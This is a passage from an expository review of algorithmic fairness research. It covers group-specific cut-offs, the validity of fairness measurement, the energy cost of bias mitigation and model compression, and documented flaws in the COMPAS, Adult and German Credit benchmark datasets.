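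The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who turned out to have the problem, and fairness by recall (also called the true positive rate), the share of everyone with the problem whom the programme would reach. Before any adjustment, recall differed substantially between groups in every setting. In Kansas, it was about 50% higher for white people, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%.

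To close the recall gap, the researchers gave each group its own cut-off score and kept the total number selected the same. They trained the models on past data, chose the cut-offs using a later period and tested the results on a period after that, because cut-offs that equalize recall one year may not do so the next. The adjustment greatly reduced the recall gaps, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point. In Kansas, a one-point loss would mean that among 500 people selected for help, five fewer would be at risk of jail.

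Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity may explain why improving fairness reduced precision so little. When a programme can help only a few people, many others just below the cut-off need help almost as much. Suppose the county replaces 40 people who each have a 50% chance of returning to jail with 40 who each have a 45% chance. On average, it reaches two fewer people who would have returned to jail, which lowers precision by 0.4 percentage points.

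The same reasoning suggests that fairness might reduce accuracy more in a programme with many places, which has to go further down the list, where extra places reach fewer people in need. The loss may also be larger if the model is much less accurate for one group. Results for Hispanic people in Kansas, who made up about 11% of the population studied, varied more than those for Black people. Three of the settings came from the researchers' own government projects, and the crowdfunding programme in the fourth was hypothetical. The study refutes the claim that fairness always greatly reduces accuracy, but four settings are too few to establish that the loss is usually small.

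Separate cut-offs also raise a legal problem because they treat people differently according to their group. The investigators in the Upstart case avoided such techniques partly because they might break fair-lending law. A method that is practical for a mental health programme may therefore be unavailable to a bank. Choosing among models that apply the same rule to everyone carries less legal risk but may not close the gap completely.

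### Four stages of measurement

Defenders also need to answer the charge that the metrics do not measure fairness. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) build on measurement modelling to propose a procedure for designing better ones. They say that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a vague idea, such as stereotyping, to a test. They want researchers to settle what the idea means before deciding how to measure it, so that people who know nothing about the software can join the discussion of its meaning.

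Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, offer a template for the task: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* divides the work into four stages, which are to contextualise, systematise, operationalise and apply. It also extends the second stage with an idea from political philosophy called fair equality of chances:

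$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d)$$

Here $b$ is a benefit or harm, $s$ and $s'$ are groups that differ in ways that should not matter, and $d$ is whatever can justify different treatment. The equation requires people with the same $d$ to have the same chance of $b$, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose an employer uses a language model to read applications for call-centre jobs and recommend whom to interview. To contextualise the task, the employer fills in the template. It might choose to measure the average gap (the amount) in unfair rejection (the concept) in the model's recommendations (the instances) for everyone who applies for these jobs in one year (the population). These choices already rule out using a convenient public collection of engineers' CVs.

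To systematise the concept, the employer must define unfair rejection. The benefit is a recommendation for interview. Gender, race and age should not affect who receives one, but experience with customers can. A two-year career break is harder to classify. It may mean someone's skills are out of date, but women take more such breaks than men to care for children. Applicants, recruiters and trade unions can argue about this without knowing how the model works.

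Suppose they agree to ignore career breaks and to treat all qualified applicants as equally deserving, and likewise all unqualified ones. The equation then becomes equalised odds. If they instead treated all applicants as equally deserving, it would become demographic parity. The framework shows what people disagree about when they prefer different metrics, though it doesn't determine which choice is right.

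Next, the employer operationalises the definition by choosing how to measure it. Two recruiters could read each application with names, gender and career breaks removed, and record whether the applicant meets the requirements. The employer also needs a rule for when the recruiters disagree, and should decide in advance how large a gap would make it stop using the assistant.

Finally, the employer applies the procedure. Suppose the recruiters find 200 men and 200 women who meet the requirements, and the assistant recommends 144 of the men (72%) and 128 of the women (64%). The gap is 8 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the employer can't rule out chance. With the same rates among 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the margin would be about 3 points and the gap would be clear.

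Wallach and colleagues would want the employer to question the result before using it. If the recruiters undervalue experience that is more common among women, some qualified women will be missing from the 200, and the gap may look smaller than it is. The employer could run a second test, changing only the name on otherwise identical applications, and compare the results. If they conflicted, the employer would need to find out why before relying on either.

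### Repairs beyond the metric

Even a valid measurement does not show what caused a gap. Any of the many choices developers make before and after training a model may be responsible. In an example Black and colleagues give from US tax audits, researchers reduced disparate impact without needing new data by training models to predict how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there had been fraud.

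Finding such causes is difficult. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* describes an exercise with 37 students who had each taken at least one machine-learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm, they had half an hour to explain a case in a field of their choice. Some who chose child welfare blamed harm to Black communities on a tool that recorded only three racial categories, although it is hard to see how this would raise their risk scores. The exercise was short and had no comparison group, so professionals might do better, but it suggests that telling people to consider the whole process is not enough. According to the paper's literature survey, researchers had also concentrated on training models and neglected earlier questions, such as whether a tool is viable at all.

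Developers who want a bias mitigation method have trouble finding out what each one does. A team that includes Buyl and De Bie checked the documentation of well-known fairness software and found that basic details were often missing or hard to find. In *BiMi Sheets* (2025), they propose a standard information sheet with six sections, covering details including a method's definition of fairness, the models it works with and the data its developers tested it on. A sheet for reweighing would state that the model must be able to accept weighted examples. The team has published 24 sheets and says that the sheets do not make methods portable from one setting to another. None of the standard labels covers energy or computing time.

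Testing also has to continue after release. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, divide this work between providers, who make a general-purpose model available, and deployers, who build it into a product or service. A provider cannot foresee every use of its model, but it can study how its design choices affect fairness and disclose who its customers are. The deployer can see what happens in use, so the employer in the call-centre example should check whom its recruiters interview, since they may ignore the assistant's advice more often for some groups. Raman and colleagues also want evaluations of broader effects on society, including who bears the burden of AI's energy use and emissions.

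Disclosure may achieve little if nobody can act on it. Wallach and colleagues warn that better measurement does not automatically lead to better practice. For example, an employer could document an 8-point gap accurately and still keep using the assistant.

### Limits that defenders accept

Buyl and De Bie take a middle position. The eight limits they identify include unreliable records of what the right decision was, the need for sensitive personal data, biases nobody anticipated and the small part an algorithm may play in the final decision. Another is that comparisons between broad groups can hide discrimination. For example, a system might accept 30 of 100 lighter-skinned men, 70 of 100 darker-skinned men, 70 of 100 lighter-skinned women and 30 of 100 darker-skinned women. The acceptance rate is 50% for men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people, yet darker-skinned women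 are accepted much less often than darker-skinned men. Checking every combination of traits helps until the groups become too small to compare reliably.

They conclude that developers should treat these limits as a disclaimer on technical tools and get help from outside computing. They add that many of the limits come from the idea of fairness itself. An admissions committee without a computer would still have to decide what fairness requires and which applicants are alike. This is a good reason to doubt that abandoning metrics would remove the problem, although a committee can change its mind about a particular applicant more easily than software can.

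Benjamin Fish and Luke Stark make a related proposal in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (2021). They ask designers to examine how faithfully a model represents a value such as fairness, how much accuracy is appropriate, and whether other people can see and contest the values the model contains. For the call-centre assistant, this would mean telling applicants that career breaks do not count and giving them a way to object if the assistant seems to penalise one. Designers would keep the mathematics but would be expected to defend their choices to the people affected. This would work best where those people have some power to make the designers respond.

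### Systems that perhaps nobody should build

Some people say that a system should not exist because they think it cannot work. Technical research can support that objection, as it did against the visa algorithm. Others object to what a system would do if it worked well. Abebe and colleagues discuss Nabil Hassein's point that making facial recognition equally accurate for all races is very different from stopping the police from using it. If the police use it to oppress Black people, recognising their faces more reliably could make that oppression worse.

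Evidence of bias can even help such a system survive. The scholar Kevin Haggerty noticed that opponents of security cameras kept arguing that the cameras did not work, which seemed to encourage the development of more powerful ones. Researchers who object to a use of facial recognition on principle should say so when they publish the technology's error rates, because otherwise the vendor can fix the errors and claim to have answered their objection.

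The four stages do not solve this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not help people decide what to measure or what to do with the result, so a team could follow it perfectly for a tool that should never have been built. Black and colleagues say that the chance of finding a less discriminatory model does not excuse using a fundamentally flawed one. The decision about whether to build the system has to be separate from repair and come first, and the people making it must be free to refuse. The questions Coston and colleagues propose could help with that decision.

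Defenders can reply that many institutions have already decided to use these systems, often without asking anyone. If a police force is using facial recognition, refusing to measure its errors will not stop the force from using it, and people it wrongly identifies will have less evidence to use in court. This is a strong reason to test systems already in use, but a much weaker reason to help develop new ones.

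### What better measurement would cost

Repair would almost certainly make some fairness work require more labour and computing. In the call-centre example, the larger test needs 4,000 qualified applicants, and two recruiters would have to read every application. At ten minutes per reading, that would take more than 1,300 hours, not counting applications from people who turn out to be unqualified. A language model may also answer differently when given the same application twice. Running each application five times to account for this would produce 20,000 recommendations instead of 4,000.

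The computation needed to search for a less discriminatory model depends on the method. Trying every subset of 10 inputs means training 1,023 models, and with 20 inputs the number exceeds a million. But recording the gap between groups for models that a company would train anyway adds very little computation. Black and colleagues expect the search to need only modest computation in most cases because lenders and employers tend to use fairly simple models. That reason applies less to an employer that uses a large language model.

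*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* accepts that nobody can test everything, and recommends prioritizing harms by how common and severe they are and whom they affect. Setting these priorities could save work as well as add it. For example, an employer concerned about unfair rejection can skip a general stereotype test that has no clear bearing on its recommendations.

Some of the burden of more careful measurement would fall on annotators. Wallach and colleagues mention annotators who burn out, receive unfair pay or read distressing text without support. Defenders who want more careful measurement should budget for decent pay and support, or they will add to the burdens on these workers that critics already object to.

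## How much energy does reducing bias use?

Critics' energy figures mostly describe large AI systems. In *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms on the Sustainability of ML-enabled Systems*, De Martino, Voria and colleagues (2025) measured the energy use of fairness methods directly in 3,360 training runs.

### A benchmark of six methods

The researchers tested six bias mitigation methods from AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit, and a baseline with no mitigation. They combined each with four common types of classifier and four datasets: Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and Mep15, which records the health-care needs of 15,830 Americans. They ran each of the 112 combinations 30 times on one computer with a laptop processor, and estimated the energy use with CodeCarbon. Every run dealt with two protected attributes, such as sex and race.

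They measured bias by adding up the sizes of three gaps between groups: the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. A total of zero means no gap on any of the three. These are the average results on the Adult dataset.

| Method | Energy (joules) | Training time (seconds) | Cumulative bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
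| None (baseline) | 277 | 2.0 | 0.52 | 86% |
| Reweighing | 271 | 2.0 | 0.19 | 85% |
| Prejudice Remover | 151 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 80% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 93 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 39% |
| Gerry Fair Classifier | 88 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 84% |
| Grid Search Reduction | 1,001 | 7.9 | 0.69 | 80% |
| Exponentiated Gradient Reduction | 5,332 | 43 | 0.15 | 80% |

Exponentiated Gradient used the most energy and had the lowest cumulative bias on all four datasets, but it reduced accuracy by two to six percentage points.

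| Dataset | Baseline energy (joules) | Exponentiated Gradient energy (joules) | Ratio | Change in cumulative bias | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 277 | 5,332 | 19 | 0.52 to 0.15 | 86% to 80% |
| Mep15 | 95 | 4,353 | 46 | 0.29 to 0.09 | 86% to 84% |
| German Credit | 30 | 1,469 | 49 | 0.34 to 0.05 | 75% to 72% |
| COMPAS | 34 | 527 | 16 | 0.77 to 0.09 | 67% to 65% |

Carbon emissions on the Adult dataset rose from 0.026 to 0.5 grams per run. CodeCarbon calculates emissions by multiplying energy use by the carbon intensity of the electricity supply, so emissions follow the same pattern as energy use.

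Methods that used more energy did not consistently reduce bias more. Grid Search used between 3.6 and 6.8 times as much energy as the baseline, yet it increased cumulative bias on Adult and Mep15. Reweighing used about as much energy as the baseline, lost at most a point of accuracy and reduced cumulative bias on every dataset. On Adult, it reduced cumulative bias almost as much as Exponentiated Gradient with a twentieth of the energy, but on COMPAS its cumulative bias was 0.33, compared with 0.09 for Exponentiated Gradient.

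Three methods often used less energy than no mitigation. De Martino and colleagues suggest that these methods may produce simpler models, which take less computing to train. Some of the savings are worthless, though, because the predictions are so inaccurate. The Meta Fair Classifier was 39% accurate on their version of the Adult dataset, while a program that predicted an income of $50,000 or less for everyone would be about 77% accurate.

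### Why one method costs so much

Exponentiated Gradient is expensive because it trains a model again and again. In each round it looks for the model $h$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\text{error}(h) + \sum_k \lambda_k \times \text{violation}_k(h)$$

Each $k$ is a fairness condition, such as equal selection rates for women and men, and $\lambda_k$ is the penalty for breaking it. After each round, the method checks which conditions the new model breaks and multiplies their penalties by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the violation. Then it trains another model with the new penalties. The result is a collection of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision. On the Adult dataset, the saved file averaged about 200 megabytes, compared with 14 for the baseline.

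The energy therefore grows roughly with the number of rounds. The ratios in the table may be too low for the smallest datasets. A baseline run on German Credit took 0.075 seconds and used 30 joules, which would mean a power draw of 400 watts, while the much longer Exponentiated Gradient runs averaged about 100 watts. The measurements for short runs probably include some energy that the computer used outside the timed training. By training time alone, Exponentiated Gradient took 200 times as long as the baseline on German Credit.

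### Relative overhead and absolute cost

Even after the nineteenfold increase, the energy used was small: 5,332 joules is about 1.5 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt light bulb for nine minutes. Fine-tuning a small version of the language model BERT took 3.1 kilowatt-hours in an earlier study, as much as about 2,100 runs of Exponentiated Gradient on Adult.

Based on the average figures, all 3,360 runs together used about half a kilowatt-hour, and Exponentiated Gradient accounted for 77% of that. De Martino and colleagues kept the processor busy for five minutes before each measurement so that it would reach a steady temperature. Even at 20 watts, each warm-up would have used 6,000 joules, more than an average run of the most energy-intensive method.

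CodeCarbon slightly underestimates energy use, the benchmark included no post-processing methods, and its figures leave out the energy used to make the computer. Even if the true total were ten times as high, it would be only about 5 kilowatt-hours. For researchers who work with tables of a few thousand rows, bias mitigation uses negligible energy.

The relative overhead matters when each training run uses a lot of energy. Retraining that small BERT model 20 times would take 62 kilowatt-hours, while doing the same with Llama 3.1 would take an impractical 430 gigawatt-hours. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues warn that the extra computing for fairness objectives can make AI less sustainable. However, their clearest example is a training technique that protects privacy, so it does not show how much computing fairness objectives add.

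### Where language-model debiasing spends energy

Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, looked at how the energy used to reduce bias depends on when developers intervene. They searched a large archive of language-processing papers, examined the first 20 results for each of two search terms, and kept eight papers that proposed a debiasing method, then added a ninth they already knew. They gave each method a rough rating for energy use, from one (low) to three (high), at each stage of training. The table below groups the nine methods by the main stage at which they use energy.

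| When the method acts | Methods | Cost rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, which builds the model from scratch | 1 | 3 |
| Further training of the whole model before it learns a task | 3 | 2 |
| Further training of small added components (adapters) | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning for a particular task | 2 | 1 |
| A direct calculation on the finished model's internal representations | 2 | 1 |

The ratings are judgements, and nine papers are too few to represent the field, but the stages do differ greatly in energy use. Hessenthaler and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training a small BERT model uses 37.3 kilowatt-hours, about 12 times as much as fine-tuning it, and that training a model with 6 billion parameters uses 103.5 megawatt-hours.

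The debiasing stage that uses the least energy for one task may not use the least overall. A model debiased during pre-training could serve many tasks, whereas developers who debias during fine-tuning must repeat the work for each task and each stereotype. Suppose debiasing doubles the energy of a 3.1 kilowatt-hour fine-tuning run. Pre-training a debiased small BERT model would then save energy only if people used it for more than 12 tasks. The model would also have to stay debiased after fine-tuning, and researchers dispute whether it would.

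Adapters avoid much of this problem because developers can train them separately and reuse them. They enlarge the model by about 1%, so each use takes slightly more energy. For a popular model, the extra energy could eventually exceed the energy saved in training.

### When saving energy changes bias

Hessenthaler and colleagues also studied whether saving energy can make a model less fair. They used knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An earlier paper had suggested that shrinking language models might reduce their bias.

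The teachers were BERT models with 12 layers, the successive steps of computation in a neural network. For each of two language tasks, the researchers trained three teachers from different random starting points, then trained students with as few as one layer. In separate experiments, they made the layers narrower and varied which of the teacher's layers they copied into the student at the start.

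One of their bias tests contains 1.9 million pairs of sentences. The first sentence in a pair might say that a physician bought a car, and the second that a woman did. The physician's gender is unknown, so the sentences neither support nor contradict each other. A model that labels them contradictory probably associates physicians with men. Other tests measured how closely the model's internal representations linked groups of people to stereotypes about gender, race, age and illness.

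On most tests, students with six to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers, and bias peaked at four layers. Students with fewer than four layers were mostly less biased, but also much less accurate. Hessenthaler and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely more on biased shortcuts in the data. That cannot fully explain the results, because a 12-layer student is as large as its teacher. The distillation process itself may add bias.

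The bias scores also varied widely among the three teachers, which differed only in their random starting points, so small differences between a student and a teacher are hard to interpret. The experiment did show that developers cannot assume a distilled model is at least as fair as the original.

### Compression in newer language models

Developers now often save memory and energy through quantization, which stores a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) less precisely. Another compression method, pruning, removes some of the weights. The evidence on how these methods affect bias is mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more stereotyping and unfairness after quantization, but less toxic language. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) still calls the effect of compression on bias an open question, though it cites two direct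 comparisons that found pruning riskier than quantization.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for some of the disagreement. They made five quantized versions of each of ten language models, gave the originals and the quantized versions 13 bias tests, and collected 5.1 million responses. Then they compared each model's answers to the same question before and after quantization.

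Hua and colleagues found that in cases where quantization did not significantly change a model's overall score on BBQ, about 14% of its answers still flipped between biased and unbiased. For example, a model might give 300 biased answers to 1,000 questions. If quantization makes 70 of those answers unbiased and 70 of the other answers biased, 14% of the answers have flipped, but the score is still 30%.

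On a test with longer conversations, the rate was 21%. A second language model classified those responses, and when a person checked its labels on other tests, only 64% of the changes it had flagged were real, so the 21% is probably too high.

The changes also affected groups differently, which an average over all groups would hide. Across the quantized versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%.

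Stronger compression had a larger effect: storing each weight in 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, while the 4-bit methods significantly changed 9% to 13%. Larger models were not consistently more stable, but none of those tested had more than 14 billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently. Answers were most likely to change when the model had been uncertain before quantization. To test whether uncertainty was the cause, the researchers trained a small model to be less certain, and more of its answers then changed after quantization.

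An apparent improvement can also be misleading. In *UniComp* (2026), a comparison of compression methods, some pruned models seemed better at resisting instructions to prefer one social group over another, probably because pruning had made them worse at following instructions of any kind.

Developers can try to control bias during compression. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a penalty for bias to a popular quantization method and reports a better balance between fairness and efficiency than existing methods. Anyone who compresses a model would still need to test it again, which also uses energy.

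### What the tests use

Hua and colleagues estimate that running one model through their 85,823 questions takes 17.35 hours on a single graphics processor, or 1,040.6 hours for all 60 models. They did not measure electricity use. At 350 to 700 watts, typical for such processors at full load, testing one model would use about 6 to 12 kilowatt-hours, at least 12 times as much as De Martino and colleagues' entire benchmark. The real figure is probably lower, because the estimate assumes that every written answer reaches its maximum length.

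The four tests that require free-text answers contain only 17% of the questions but account for 81% of the estimated hours. BBQ, with 29,238 multiple-choice questions, takes about one hour. Tests that resemble real conversations may be more informative, but they take far longer to run.

This is still tiny compared with the energy used to train a large model. Even at 100 times the higher estimate, testing Llama 3.1 would use 1,200 kilowatt-hours, less than 0.01% of the energy used to train it. Testing uses a significant amount of energy only when developers repeat it for a very large number of versions of a model.

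### Cheaper ways to reduce bias

Some ordinary engineering practices may reduce bias without specialised methods. Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness on a budget, across the board*, tested several of them in 5,940 training runs on datasets about reoffending, income, marketing, credit and crime.

One practice, min-max scaling, puts every column of a table on a scale from zero to one:

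$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Without this step, income in dollars may dominate age in years because its numbers are bigger. Other practices included balancing the sizes of the groups of examples, filling in missing values and keeping only the most useful columns. In mutation testing, developers make small changes to the inputs and check whether the predictions stay consistent.

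Min-max scaling worked best for clustering, which groups records without using labelled examples. Mutation testing improved fairness in classification, especially on data about reoffending, credit and crime. The results depended heavily on the dataset and the task. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025), an earlier and smaller study of 45 experiments by the same team, had found mutation testing less effective than other practices.

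In this research, "cost" means lost predictive performance, not energy, but most of these practices should use little extra electricity. Min-max scaling takes one quick pass through the data, and discarding surplus examples can reduce the energy used in training. Results for reweighing offer some support for this expectation, since it also changes only the data and used about as much energy as the baseline. Practices that duplicate examples or repeatedly estimate missing values could use more energy.

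### The measurement that would settle it

The largest uncertainty is how much energy developers use to train large language models to be safe and fair. They usually do this after pre-training, and Lambert and Luccioni found no energy figures for that stage. It could use very little. If a developer pre-trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then trains it for fairness on 1 billion, the second stage would use a ten-thousandth of the energy, assuming that each token takes the same amount. Some training methods have the model write many answers to each question and then score them, which would use much more energy. Failed attempts would add to the total.

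A developer could find out by starting with one pre-trained model and making two versions, with the same further training except that one also gets fairness training. The developer would meter the electricity for both, including abandoned runs and bias tests. It would then need to measure both versions in use, because even a small difference per answer can add up:

$$\text{extra energy} = \text{training} + \text{testing} + (\text{number of answers} \times \text{extra energy per answer})$$

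Suppose an answer normally takes 0.3 watt-hours, and fairness training makes answers slightly longer, so that each takes 1% more energy. Over a billion answers, the increase would be 3,000 kilowatt-hours, which might be more than the fairness training itself used. Fairness training could also make answers shorter and save energy.

Independent researchers would have to check whether the second version was fairer in the tasks people use it for. They should also compare it with methods that use less energy, as the results for Reweighing suggest that the method using the most energy is not always worth it.

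Critics and developers could agree in advance on what share of a model's lifetime energy would be too much for fairness training. If it used less than 1%, say, critics would have little reason to object to that energy use, though they could still object to the model's total. If it used 20%, developers would have a strong reason to look for a method that uses less energy, and fairness researchers would have a strong reason to report energy use alongside every improvement in fairness.

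## Do findings on the standard tabular datasets hold up?

Bias mitigation on tabular data uses very little electricity, but it is only worth doing if the improvements are real. Most of the evidence for these improvements comes from the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. Researchers have since found mistakes in these datasets, large random variation in the results, and comparisons that gave some methods an unfair advantage.

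### Errors in COMPAS and German Credit

Michelle Bao and colleagues argued in 2021 that the COMPAS dataset, which ProPublica compiled for a news investigation, is a poor general test of fairness methods. According to *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on trade-offs between fairness criteria, they objected that the data lacks a reliable record of reoffending and may misstate people's race. They also objected that racial bias affects the other facts a model learns from, and that the way people came to be in the data may distort the results.

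*Beyond Incompatibility* accepts these objections but still uses COMPAS, with a warning, because its method improves on an earlier one that other researchers had tested on COMPAS. This practice can keep a flawed benchmark in use for years. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, credits COMPAS with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness. It also reports advice against demonstrating new methods on COMPAS, because the results might mislead people debating criminal justice.

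*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a simpler mistake in how ProPublica calculated two-year reoffending rates. ProPublica left out people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended but kept those who had, which inflated the rate. Suppose 100 people have full two-year records and 40 of them reoffended. Another 50 have shorter records, and 12 of those have already reoffended. Leaving out all 50 gives a rate of 40%. Leaving out only the 38 who had not reoffended gives 52 out of 112, or 46%.

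The mistake therefore makes reoffending look more common than it was, and a model trained on the data will learn the inflated rate. The mistake does not affect ProPublica's best-known finding, which is about false positive rates, because those rates cover only people who did not reoffend and the mistake added nobody to that group.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, left the German Credit dataset out of a large comparison of methods because it is small, dates from 1973 to 1975 and does not reveal customers' sex. One column appears to give customers' sex but does not, so any gap between men and women calculated from it is meaningless. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found that 10 of 22 publications using the dataset nevertheless claimed to have extracted sex or gender from it.

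### Adult's income threshold

A less obvious flaw in Adult is the $50,000 income threshold in its standard task. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the dataset to a supplement to a 1994 US government survey and rebuilt it with people's exact incomes. The median income that year was $26,000, and the threshold was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

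A program that predicted a low income for every woman would be correct for about 89% of them. This helps explain why a standard model is 85% accurate overall but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. In other applications, models often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

Ding and colleagues then moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000 and tested one mitigation method from each stage of training. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The threshold also changed the trade-off between fairness criteria. When an in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the remaining gap in true positive rates grew steadily with the threshold. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that estimates of this gap became too uncertain to compare methods.

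The income threshold can affect how much accuracy is lost by selecting men and women at equal rates. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners. With 100 of each, even a perfect predictor would have to get 20 of the 200 people wrong to equalize the rates, an accuracy loss of 10 points. If a lower threshold put 70 men and 40 women above it, the loss would be 15 points. A method that loses little accuracy on Adult may therefore lose much more on the same people with a different threshold.

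Other researchers have since changed the income threshold. *FETA* (2022) uses $30,000 because Ding and colleagues found the most severe unfairness around that level. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) tries the median income in newer census data, which is $45,000 in its Connecticut sample and $31,100 in its Utah sample. None of these thresholds is correct in general, so researchers should report results for several.

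### Missing groups and missing details

Sound data can still mislead if researchers discard the inconvenient parts. Simson and colleagues examined 280 experiments from 142 publications, covering 36 tabular datasets. None of the datasets recorded religion, which anti-discrimination laws widely protect. Three included information about disability or health, but no experiment treated it as a protected attribute.

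The COMPAS dataset divides defendants into six racial categories. Simson and colleagues could determine how 59 publications handled these categories. One kept all six, 38 dropped some, and 20 merged some. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59 publications. Asian and Native American defendants appeared as separate groups only in the publication that kept all six categories.

These groups are very small, so any comparison involving them would be unreliable. Simson and colleagues accept this but want researchers to publish the result with a margin of error instead of removing these people from the data. Researchers who test a method on two groups should also state that the method may not work for six.

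Many papers leave out details that others need to check the work. In half of the 262 experiments that involved prediction, readers could not be sure which inputs the model used. In 16% they could not tell what it was predicting. Source code was available for only 39% of all 280 experiments.

To find out whether such details matter, Simson and colleagues studied Bank Marketing, a dataset about a Portuguese bank's calls to sell savings deposits. Nine papers had prepared it in seven ways, which differed in the version of the data used, whether age, job or marital status was the protected attribute, and where the age groups were divided. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven preparations and ranked them by performance and by how closely they met equalised odds. They compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Performance rankings were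 fairly similar (0.747 on average), but fairness rankings were almost unrelated (0.04).

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. A model that treats young and old customers alike may still treat married and single customers differently, so studies that use different protected attributes measure different things. But a reader who sees "Bank Marketing" in two papers may wrongly assume that their results are comparable.

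The study covers publications up to 2021. A check of papers from 2023 found mostly the same habits, although many researchers had adopted newer census data. The older datasets are still in use. For example, *FairRF*, from 2026, tests its method on Adult, COMPAS, Bank Marketing and German Credit.

### Whether retrained models agree

Most fairness studies report results for one trained model or a handful. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, investigated how much those results depend on the particular sample of people in the training data. Their method works as follows:

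1. Divide the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Draw records at random from the training set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. This is called a bootstrap sample. It includes some people several times and others not at all. Draw 101 such samples.
3. Train one model on each sample.
4. Have all 101 models classify every person in the test set.
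5. For each person, calculate self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree.
6. If self-consistency reaches a chosen minimum, such as 0.75, use the majority's answer. Otherwise, abstain and leave the decision to some other process.

If $B_0$ of the $B$ models predict one outcome and $B_1$ predict the other, then

$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

The fraction is the proportion of all pairs of models that disagree. Ten models make 45 pairs, which gives these results:

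| Votes | Pairs that disagree | Self-consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Use the majority's answer |
| 9 to 1 | 9 | 0.80 | Use the majority's answer |
| 8 to 2 | 16 | 0.64 | Abstain |
| 5 to 5 | 25 | 0.44 | Abstain |

At least 87 of the 101 models must agree to reach 0.75. Models that agree may still all be making the same mistake.

On COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues used random forests, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. About half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so whether a model labelled them as future reoffenders was close to a coin toss. This was equally true of both racial groups. Predictions on Adult were much more stable, though less stable for men than for women.

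Cooper and colleagues also tested a second version of the method that abstains less often. It groups the models, takes a vote within each group, then compares the groups' answers. The table shows gaps in error rates in percentage points, including those for a large set of 2017 New York mortgage records.

| Data and groups | Error compared | Expected gap for single models | First version | Second version |
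|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | False negatives | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS, white and non-white defendants | False positives | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Mortgages, Hispanic or Latino applicants and others | False negatives | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Gaps were small or statistically indistinguishable from zero on all but two tasks, one of which was Adult. Cooper and colleagues conclude that fairness methods are often unnecessary on these benchmarks because there is little unfairness to remove.

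In these examples, averaging over many models matters more than abstention. The expected gap on COMPAS was only 2.1 points to begin with, and the first version of the method made it slightly larger. To see the effect of averaging, suppose one model's false positive rate is 7 points higher for group A, a second model's is 5 points higher for group B, and a third's is 1 point higher for group A. A paper about either of the first two would report a substantial gap, but averaged over all three, group A's rate is only 1 point higher.

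This noise can make a useless method look effective. If a researcher happens to start from the model with a 7-point gap, almost any retraining will produce a smaller gap.

### What a small average gap can hide

An institution usually uses one model, and that model's errors affect the people the institution judges. An average gap near zero across many models doesn't help those people unless the institution uses the models' combined vote, as Cooper and colleagues suggest.

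Abstention can also hide a disparity, because the error rates in the table cover only the people who got a prediction. Suppose 100 qualified people apply from each of two groups, and a model wrongly rejects 10 from group A and 20 from group B. The new procedure abstains on 10 people from group A, 5 of whom the model would have wrongly rejected, and on 30 from group B, 15 of whom it would have wrongly rejected. The error rates among the remaining people are 5 out of 90 (5.6%) and 5 out of 70 (7.1%). The gap has fallen from 10 percentage points to less than 2, but three times as many people from group B as from group A now have to wait for someone else to decide.

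Cooper and colleagues did see unequal abstention on Adult, though they say it is uncommon. They also make a reasonable case for abstaining. On Adult, the models' predictions would have been wrong almost 40% of the time for the people on whom the first version of their method abstained, compared with 17% for everyone. Whether abstaining helps depends on who decides instead.

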